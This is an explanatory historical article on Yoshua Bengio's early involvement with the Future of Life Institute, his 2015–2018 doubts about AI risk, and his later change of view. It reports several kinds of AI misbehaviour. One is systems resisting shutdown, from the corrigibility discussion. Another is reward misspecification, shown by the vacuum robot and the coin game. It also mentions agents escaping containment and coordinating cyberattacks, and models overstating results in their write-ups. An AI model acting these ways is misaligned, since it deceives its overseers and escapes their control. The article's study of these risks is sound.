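# Yoshua Bengio's early links to the Future of Life Institute, 2015–2017

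## The Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 open letter

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He is now among the best-known scientists warning that AI could be catastrophic. Between 2015 and 2017 he publicly doubted such warnings, but he also took part in several projects of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that treated the warnings as serious. He signed two of its open letters in 2015, spoke at its conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements that came out of that conference.

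In early 2015 Bengio headed the machine learning laboratory at the Université de Montréal. MIT Technology Review, in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), ranked his group among the world's leading deep learning groups. People in the field often grouped him with Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for both the University of Toronto and Google. The blogger Korbonits, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, called the three "the holy trinity of deep learning" and believed that, on a short list of prominent signers who were AI experts, only Bengio still worked solely in academia. Korbonits thought their signatures carried weight because nobody knew better what the technology could do.

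FLI was less than a year old. Its co-founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark. The University of Washington, in *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), described it as a volunteer organisation that sought to reduce existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). At the time it focused on human-level AI, which can do roughly everything a human mind can.

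Public alarm about AI had grown during 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted that AI would soon be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race. *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, an article in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science, quoted both men to disagree with them. It also quoted Bengio on the other side, worried about fear-mongering. Four authors who also signed FLI's letter had put the long-term concern more soberly in an article excerpted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can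 control it.

### The conference of 2–5 January 2015

FLI's first large project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, reported that FLI organised it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also in Cambridge, and that Tallinn paid for it. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the purpose was to find research directions that would help people gain the most from AI while avoiding its pitfalls.

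The programme had four themes, each with a review talk on the opening morning and a three-hour session later. The economics session covered how to benefit from AI while limiting the damage to jobs. In the session on human-level AI, researchers including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind discussed whether, when and how it would arrive. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about the idea that AI might improve itself very rapidly. The last morning covered law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and rules for military systems. Most of the AI researchers present put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015).

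FLI invited no journalists and held the meeting under what it called Chatham House rules. The usual Chatham House rule lets people repeat what they heard without naming the speaker, but FLI's version barred anyone from sharing talks or statements without the speaker's permission. Popular Science reported in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that roughly 70 researchers attended and that the organisers would not provide a complete list of attendees in the days after the meeting.

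### Whether Bengio was there

FLI later published three records of who took part, and Bengio is in none of them. *The Future of AI* (2015), an alphabetical list of participants with short biographies, goes from Joscha Bach straight to Margaret Boden. The programme does not list Bengio as a speaker, panellist or organiser, and the caption to the group photograph, which identifies nearly 80 people, does not name him.

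None of these three records is complete. The writer Sam Harris is in the photograph but not on the participant list, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch is on the list but not in the photograph. A guest could in principle be missing from all three, but this is hard to believe of Bengio, one of the most famous people in the field, at a meeting where FLI printed biographies of even doctoral students. His absence from all three is strong evidence that he did not attend, and nothing in them suggests that he did.

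Any confusion on this point may come from a later conference, which FLI also held in Puerto Rico, in the same week of the year as the 2015 one. The January 2019 conference was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's term for AI with broad, human-like ability, and Bengio did speak there. The programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists him as giving a talk called "Challenges towards AGI" on the morning of 6 January, and then debating possible paths to AGI with Bostrom and two others.

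### The text of the open letter

On 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended, FLI announced the open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) summarised its argument that AI was progressing fast enough for researchers to study how to make it robust and beneficial as well as more capable. FLI's founders and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell led the drafting, with help from other researchers, some of whom also signed the letter.

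Most of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is descriptive. The signers define AI research as the building of agents that perceive and act in some environment, and list recent successes such as speech recognition and machine translation. They point out that once such systems have commercial value, even small improvements attract money for more research. They claim a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They consider the possible benefits huge and do not rule out an end to disease and poverty. They mention risks only as "potential pitfalls", which they do not specify.

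The signers then recommend more research on making capable AI systems robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They want lawyers, economists and philosophers to join in, and they close by saying that the work is important and timely and can begin at once.

The letter contains no call for a ban, a pause or a new law, no estimate of the chance of human extinction, and no claim that extinction is likely. The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. FLI also took no firm position on the level of risk, writing in its FAQ that nobody yet knew whether AI over the coming decades would be more like the internet, with small risks compared to its large benefits, or more like nuclear technology.

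Much of the press read the letter differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) told readers of the technology site CNET that the signers had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. The letter contains no such pledge. Popular Science called it "a pretty bloodless affair". Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

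Selman did not speak for everyone. FLI described research into superintelligence as an important part of the letter, and within days Musk had promised $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer. *Popular Science* then added a note to its article, admitting that it might have underplayed FLI's interest in the subject. The signers included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had spent years working on how to control superintelligent machines. LeCun also signed, though he thought human-level AI was such a difficult goal that superintelligence was moot for the foreseeable future. Because people who disagreed about existential risk signed the same letter, Bengio's signature does not show what he believed about it.

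### The research priorities document

The letter came with a longer document full of examples, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Daniel Dewey was then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The three authors thank 17 people by name for feedback, "and many others", but Bengio is not one of the 17. They were still revising the document on 23 January, nearly two weeks after FLI announced the letter, so the earliest signers cannot have approved the document's final wording.

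The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. One of the computer science topics is called validity. A mathematical proof that an AI system behaves correctly has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a system can still fail its users if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong thing to require. An example of a badly chosen ψ comes from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Engineers instruct a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, when they should have specified a clean floor. Because the robot can empty its own container, it will satisfy ψ by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up.

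The long-term section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One problem is that a system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent this, including being switched off or given other work by a human. The paper proposes research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such changes, and suggests that it may be possible to design a system's goals with this in mind.

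"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that a modest research effort is worth starting early even if human-level AI is unlikely, provided the chance of building it is not negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. According to the paper, researchers disagree widely about the chance of success, but few would say with great confidence that it is negligible. The paper gives the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

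"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses superintelligence last, mostly through quotation. It cites a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, whose members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research on the behaviour of complex systems. It also cites a Stanford study's questions about whether humans could lose control of superintelligent machines and how this might happen. The paper gives no probability of its own, but says further research could extend or criticise existing work on the subject.

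In the published version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added a reply to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI". They "vigorously contest" that description.

### Who signed, and when

The number of signatures grew fast. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), CSER counted more than 70 on 11 January, and the University of Washington reported hundreds three days later. The letter had nearly 7,000 by the time AAAI's magazine printed it in the Winter 2015 issue. FLI's web page gives "over 8,000" in its text and 11,251 on its counter.

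Bengio is the thirteenth signatory listed in the *AI Magazine* printing of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), directly after LeCun and Hinton. The magazine's editor introduced the names as those of the earliest signatories, "reproduced in order and as they signed". If that is literally true, Bengio signed before Norvig, Google's director of research, who is fourteenth. CSER named Norvig as a signatory on 11 January, so Bengio would have signed by then too.

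There are reasons not to read the list literally. Somebody probably arranged the names, since DeepMind's three founders appear together, then the two founders of the AI company Vicarious, then the three pioneers of deep learning, and later a block of staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. CSER's notice of 11 January also lists the best-known signers of the first day but omits LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, which would be odd if all three had signed. The omission is only weak evidence, since the notice names fewer than half of the 70.

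Bengio had signed the letter by 12 May 2015, when the Korbonits blog post listed him among the signers. He quite possibly signed in January, but the exact date is unknown. FLI's web page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, but the letter had been public since January, so that date does not show when people signed.

### The autonomous weapons letter

FLI helped to organise another open letter that summer, which made a much more specific demand. Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh presented it on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 from other people. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban on such weapons, later counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers. Bengio was one of the researchers.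 The list of signers reproduced by the online magazine Ecohustler again places him next to Hinton and identifies him as a professor at the Université de Montréal.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. These include armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a set description, but not cruise missiles or drones whose targets a human chooses. The signers expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. They argued that if one major military power went ahead, others would follow, and that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap, spread to the black market and reach terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

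The danger here is that people will misuse AI. It doesn't depend on superintelligence or on machines escaping human control, so a scientist could sign the letter without any view on existential risk. The signers also had a professional motive, because they feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. Bengio gave much the same reason two years later, when Musk and other company founders issued a follow-up letter on weapons. Bengio, by then a founder of the Montreal company Element AI, warned that turning AI into a weapon could "hurt the further development of AI's good applications" (Fortune, 2017).

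## Why Bengio doubted that AI threatened humanity

In the years when he signed FLI's letters, Bengio also told journalists that the most serious warnings about AI were unrealistic. He did not set out his whole argument in one place, and most of it comes from two Popular Science articles of early 2015, a January 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, and a long conversation in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford's 2018 book of interviews with AI researchers. He also joined LeCun, Hassabis and three other scientists on a 2015 panel about the "singularity", the supposed moment when AI overtakes humanity. Futurism's *Experts Weigh In* names the six speakers but does not report what each argued.

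Bengio doubted that AI threatened humanity because he thought that it advanced slowly, that it lacked some basic abilities, and that machines did not redesign themselves. He also thought that misuse was a more immediate danger and that talk of extinction was itself harmful.

### Slow progress

MIT Technology Review asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", a phrase of Musk's. He replied that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said journalists liked the story of an inventor in a garage with one amazing idea, and companies liked to say that AI was almost here and that they would deliver it. He thought the recent successes rested on many years of small advances, some as mundane as more data and computing power.

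Gradual progress is reassuring because it gives people time to notice a danger and respond. LeCun drew that conclusion in a remark that Scott Alexander quoted in his May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. LeCun thought society should prepare for an AI uprising even if it was very unlikely, but added that, as Bengio had written, "we have quite a bit of time".

Bengio told Ford that AI research was like climbing a hill and seeing the hills behind it only near the top, an image he credited to LeCun. Nobody could tell how many hills remained before human-level AI, so Bengio refused to guess a date. He said only that it would not happen in the next few years.

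The same interview gives a reason to doubt this reassurance. Bengio told Ford that he was amazed by the photo captions his group's software produced in 2014, and that a year earlier he would not have believed them possible so soon. He also had not expected the breakthroughs in speech recognition, translation or the game of Go. If leading researchers could not foresee such results a year ahead, they could not promise much warning of more dangerous ones.

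### Missing abilities

In 2012 Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). He added, "But ask me again in 10 years."

By 2016 Bengio could say more exactly what AI lacked. One gap was unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns from raw data without human labels. To teach a car to recognise pedestrians, people had to mark them in huge numbers of images, but humans and animals don't learn to see that way. Machines were also still far from understanding language. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he would credit a machine with understanding once it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it.

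In his conversation with Ford, Bengio also said that AI lacked causal understanding. Someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do, but machine learning systems learned the statistics of their training data and struggled in situations very different from it.

Bengio's own research aimed to close these gaps. His laboratory was working on unsupervised learning, and he expected that better-designed neural networks would eventually reason and plan. The argument would therefore hold only until he or somebody else built such networks.

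### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the fear about superintelligence rests on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people could, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the newer term "recursive self-improvement". If the process were fast, people might have no chance to correct a mistake in the first machine before its successors escaped their control.

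Bengio told MIT Technology Review that this was "not how AI is built these days". A neural network learns by adjusting many internal numbers until its answers fit its training examples. People choose the examples, the network's structure and the procedure that adjusts the numbers. Bengio accepted that a machine improves itself in this process, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". A network trained on a million photographs gets better at recognising photographs but not at designing networks, which is the skill Good's argument depends on.

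Selman's objection was broader and would also apply to future methods. He told Popular Science in 2015 that some problems grow in difficulty so quickly that even unlimited resources would not solve them, so more computing power would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Bengio argued similarly in *Superintelligence*, a blog post from early 2022, that many kinds of computation become exponentially harder. He thought it far from certain that anyone could build AI wildly more intelligent than people.

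Some researchers had produced theoretical designs for self-improving machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sat on the 2015 panel with Bengio, proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change serves its original goals. Bengio's objection concerned the systems that laboratories were actually building.

### Misuse and the cost of alarm

Bengio told MIT Technology Review that, for the foreseeable future, he worried less about computers taking over the world than about bad military uses of AI, manipulative advertising and job losses. He wanted society to agree on a response rather than leave matters to "the law of the jungle".

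He gave Ford more detail two years later. Because AI had no moral understanding, he thought it wrong to let a machine decide whether to kill someone or free a prisoner. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on killer robots, and he reported that KAIST had since promised to keep a human in the loop. He considered political advertising targeted by AI dangerous for democracy, and warned that a government could use existing science to build a "Big Brother society" within a few years. He did not trust companies to police themselves and wanted governments to regulate AI wherever it affected society.

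Even if all of this is true, AI could still threaten humanity later. Misuse is a reason to worry less about extinction only if the two problems compete for attention, money or laws. Bengio thought they competed, at least for attention. He told Ford that fear of superintelligence was perhaps distracting people from problems that governments and companies could act on immediately.

He also believed that alarm itself was harmful. In March 2015 he told Popular Science that fear-mongering could confuse the public and turn away investors and students. He feared for his colleagues' safety too, because people who believed the claims of extreme danger "might take people like us as targets". LeCun similarly wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. These are good reasons to speak carefully about a risk, but they are not evidence of how large it is.

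### What the argument left open

None of Bengio's claims implied that dangerous AI was impossible. His points about slow progress and missing abilities concerned timing. He limited his point about self-improvement to current methods and told Ford that things might be different in a few decades. His points about misuse and the downsides of alarm concerned priorities.

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mocked the fear of superintelligence, but even it noted that Bengio had answered Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "without slamming the door on the future unknown". In his 2022 post, Bengio went further and wrote that people would be able to build AI smarter than themselves, though he rejected the habit of putting a date on it.

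His doubts were therefore compatible with the 2015 open letter, which contains no claim about extinction. In 2016 he agreed that people should be talking about the eventual consequences of AI, and in 2018 he said it was "fine that some people study the question" of superintelligence. Selman likewise told Popular Science that superintelligence was a subject for "a few people". Krakovna told the magazine that FLI had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. That aim would have suited Bengio, who was worried about his field's reputation.

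Some tension remains between the letter and Bengio's views. The document that accompanied the letter included superintelligence among its research topics, while Bengio in 2018 called scenarios of runaway self-improvement "science fiction" and wanted the debate to concentrate on short-term problems. But accepting a small research effort is compatible with objecting to frightening headlines, and Bengio did both within a few months in 2015.

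### How others classified him

Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex that sceptics and worriers disagreed less than the press suggested. By his account, the sceptics repeatedly argued that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish. Alexander agreed with both points and believed that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Some of them, including Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in a 2014 survey, who gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Both camps also thought that a few bright people should start on the early stages of the problem. In Alexander's view, they differed on when to start preparing, which depended largely on whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody could deal with the problem once it appeared.

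This describes Bengio in 2015 and 2016 well, but it fits the Ford interview less well, because there he also called the scenarios unrealistic and said they took up too much of the debate.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about advanced AI, argued over the 2016 interview within days of its publication. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V (2016) grouped Bengio with LeCun and Andrew Ng of Baidu as researchers who publicly doubted that AI capable of causing human extinction was imminent. Krakovna replied that the three were sceptical in different ways, since Ng thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead, whereas LeCun and Bengio approved of people thinking about long-term safety. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected to putting any of them on a "side". David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, later added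 that Bengio had changed his position on the issue.

V_V and Krakovna do not really contradict each other, since a person can think a danger remote and still want someone to study it. However, Krakovna's evidence was weak. She relied on Bengio's statement that "we ought to be talking about these things", which he said in answer to a question about the consequences of AI in general, before moving straight on to misuse. His later remark to Ford supports her better, as does a 2023 essay in which he recalled thinking it good that some people studied AI safety.

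### Replies to the argument

Manfred, a commenter on V_V's post, pointed out that Bengio had thoroughly addressed imminent extinction but not extinction further in the future, which still seemed important. Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory, similarly thought the stakes were high enough to justify some early work even if the chance of disaster was small, although the press often presented him as a sceptic. The 2015 research priorities document makes the same case by comparing such work to home insurance.

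Delay is riskier still if a breakthrough can come without warning. Russell pointed out that the physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford dismissed atomic energy.

But there was a serious case for delaying work on AI safety. Nobody could have worked out the rules of aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew, and early safety work might be wasted if future AI turned out to be quite unlike present AI. Bengio set out this argument in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) to answer it, and admitted that he "used to think exactly like this". The computer scientist David McAllester took the danger of self-improving machines seriously, but he expected the first general AI systems to be safe and to provide a way of testing safety ideas.

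Another weakness was that several of Bengio's claims described the methods of the time. He was right that the neural networks of 2016 needed large amounts of human labelling and did not write programs. But he could not infer from this how long those limits would last, and by his own account researchers were trying to overcome them.

### What Bengio later gave up

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He read Russell's book *Human Compatible*, about AI systems whose goals conflict with human intentions, before it was published in 2019. He followed the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course.

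ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, though not at once. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He believed that its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. This undermined his picture of AI progress as one hill after another, because researchers seemed to have climbed a large one without a new idea.

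His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. The FAQ gives the same range for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence, and puts his earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years, so these figures are all approximate.

Bengio also gave up his objection to the idea of self-improving AI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he described how self-improvement could happen without a machine that rewrites its own code. A company that trained one AI to match the best human AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, which would multiply its research staff. The copies would help build a more capable AI, which would speed up the research again. He thought this might lead from human-level AI to superintelligence within months.

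He also stopped arguing that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. In the FAQ he asked whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change was already causing droughts. He observed that public attention to extinction had sped up political discussion of AI, and he expected this to help with current harms too.

Bengio kept other parts of his old argument. In 2023 he still believed that AI lacked some fundamental pieces, mainly for deliberate reasoning, but he now thought researchers might supply them within a few years. He still worried about misuse and now also feared that malicious people could use AI to cause catastrophes.

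He also came to see uncertainty about AI as a reason to act. In 2018 he told Ford that "we have no clue" when human-level AI would arrive, and he was not concerned. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that if scientists did not know whether AI could be dangerous, "it means we must act to protect ourselves". AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* lists that statement below his 2018 dismissal of the danger.

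Bengio later thought that he had been "looking the other way", and he suggested that researchers take comfort in reassuring arguments because they want to see their work as good. That may be true of him, but the arguments could still have been right. His account of what he used to believe is easier to trust because it closely matches what he told interviewers at the time.

In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his recent research pointed to a technical solution.

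### The evidence by late 2026

Bengio's 2016 description of how people build AI is now out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. By September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision.

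According to Salvaggio, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they once would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio was wary because Anthropic had commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

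However, AI research involves more than writing code and running experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed technique in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The researchers chose models that had not been trained on the paper describing the technique and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

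This was a single method and an early version of the test, so it cannot settle how close AI is to full self-improvement. It does suggest that people still supplied an important part of the process in October 2026. AI now speeds up the development of its successors, which Bengio did not expect in 2016, but it does not yet carry out Good's whole cycle by itself.

Researchers have largely filled the gaps in learning and language that Bengio named. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he explained that today's models first learn by imitating a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised, which nobody has to label. They then learn by trial and error to reason through problems and to act in the outside world. He connected this training with recent cases of AI agents escaping containment and coordinating cyberattacks, and warned that such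 behaviour could become more severe as the models improve.

Current models still do some ordinary work less well than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

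## What Bengio said and heard at Asilomar

FLI's second large conference, Beneficial AI 2017, took place at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, directly after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. FLI's Ariel Conn published the programme and the names of the people in the group photograph in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). Bengio is in the photograph, so he certainly attended this one.

Bengio appeared on stage twice. On the morning of 6 January he gave the second of five opening talks, after the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and before Krakovna, Russell and the law professor Ryan Calo. The next morning he joined a panel on human-level AI with Hassabis, LeCun, Schmidhuber, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute and three others. FLI's questions for that session were whether, when and how people would create human-level AI, what obstacles remained, and how to make future systems more robust.

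Bengio was on the programme as an expert on building AI, and he was not on either of that afternoon's two panels closer to FLI's main concern. On the first, Musk, Bostrom, Russell and six others discussed what would probably happen after somebody built human-level AI. On the second, a group including Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed what technical research could improve the outcome.

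### Why deep learning works

Bengio called his talk "Creating Human-Level AI". FLI soon posted a video, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) introduced the talk as being about "paths forward to human-level artificial intelligence". His slides are mostly short notes but set out the argument clearly.

In *Creating Human-Level AI*, Bengio (2017) argued that machine learning needs five ingredients to approach AI: large amounts of data, flexible models, enough computing power, efficient ways to compute an answer, and good built-in assumptions, which he called "powerful priors". Without these priors, a learning system runs into the "curse of dimensionality", where the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so no collection of examples can cover them all.

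Bengio relied on the assumption of compositionality, the idea that complicated things are combinations of simpler ones, as sentences are combinations of words. He imagined a network that detects whether a person wears glasses, is female or is a child. Three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of person, and twenty features give more than a million. A method that treats every kind as a separate case needs examples of each. But if a network can learn each feature separately from 100 examples, it needs at most 2,000 examples for all twenty, and it can recognise a girl with glasses even if its training examples included none.

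This works only if the network learns the right features, and Bengio's next slides gave reasons to think that networks often did not.

### "Still far away"

Under the heading "Where We Are: Still Far Away", Bengio wrote that every industrial success so far had come from supervised learning, which depends on human-labelled examples. He also wrote that networks "cheat" by relying on superficial clues. A network might classify a picture as containing an animal because there is greenery in the background. Such a network has not learned "animal" and "greenery" as separate features, so it loses the advantage of compositionality and fails when an animal appears somewhere unusual.

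Children are better than machines at learning without labels, and Bengio noted that two-year-olds know some intuitive physics. The closest equivalent in machine learning was the generative model, which learns to produce new data similar to its training data. In one type, the generative adversarial network, one network produces images while a second tries to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. Bengio showed synthetic images of bedrooms and volcanoes made with such methods. He admitted that the volcanoes involved "cheating", because their training had used many labels. He also still found these models hard to train and poor at extracting abstract ideas.

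His list of what was missing included the gaps in unsupervised learning, causes and language that he had described to journalists. He also listed more computing power and the ability to learn from a single example and to connect events over very different lengths of time.

One item on the list bore directly on safety. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Bengio wanted "model-based" versions, in which the system first learns to predict the effects of its actions and can then test actions without taking them. He wrote that this could help it reason about "rarely observed dangerous states". A self-driving car, for example, cannot safely learn to avoid crashes by trial and error. So for Bengio, some research that would make AI more capable would also make it safer, which may help explain why he saw no conflict between his work and FLI's aims.

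### AI that acts in the world

Near the end, Bengio showed a slide called "AI Acting in the World". He wrote that people could have an AI that understands the world "but does not have significant influence in it". But in practice, he added, they would want active AIs, which would need to incorporate human values and possibly learn them. He named inverse reinforcement learning as a method.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver slows down near a school even when late for work, for example, the system might infer that the driver cares more about children's safety than about punctuality.

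A basic difficulty with the method is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The driver, for example, may care only about avoiding a fine. A function that gives every outcome a score of zero fits any behaviour, since no action is better than another. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want and how often they make mistakes.

Bengio raised a different problem, that people do not agree on ethics, and concluded that "some form of learning will be a necessary ingredient". This disagreement is a good reason not to expect programmers to write a single agreed list of rules, but turning to learning does not settle whose behaviour the machine should learn from, or what it should do when its teachers disagree. Bengio ended the slide by asking, "How will we train wise AI?"

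On the next slide, Bengio described new research on the hypothesis that a good internal picture of the world separates the things an agent can control independently. He wrote that a system can discover these only by acting. For example, an infant who pushes a cup across a table learns that the cup and the table are separate objects. Nobody can push the sun, so a system would have to understand it by analogy. If this is right, an AI that understood the world but never acted would find some things harder to learn, which would be a reason to build active AIs besides their usefulness.

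### A comparison with Scientist AI

Eight years later, Bengio proposed building something like the passive AI he had mentioned in passing at Asilomar. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories to explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The system has no goals of its own and takes no actions beyond giving these estimates.

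The resemblance between Scientist AI and the 2017 slide is an interpretation, and there is some evidence that the idea did not develop directly from the slide. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he had had the intuitions behind Scientist AI for "almost two years". The general idea was also not new in 2017, since Bostrom and others had already written about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions.

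The 2017 slide and the 2025 proposal also differ in what the passive AI lacks. Bengio and colleagues distinguished three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The AI on the slide lacks influence, which concerns only affordances. The 2025 proposal restricts affordances and also tries to prevent the system from having goals. Preventing goals matters because a system that can only talk may still influence the people who listen to it.

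Bengio had also become much less confident that training could give an active AI the right values. The 2025 paper gives the example of an AI trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the AI ignored the coin and went to the end of the level anyway. This error is much like that of the network that mistook greenery for an animal, but here the AI had learned the wrong goal, and a capable AI may do harm in pursuing the wrong goal.

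The practical objection from 2017 remained, since people still wanted active AIs. Bengio's first answer was to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), he accepted that agents were "what the world is demanding and building". He now planned to turn the predictor itself into an agent by having it estimate how likely an action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

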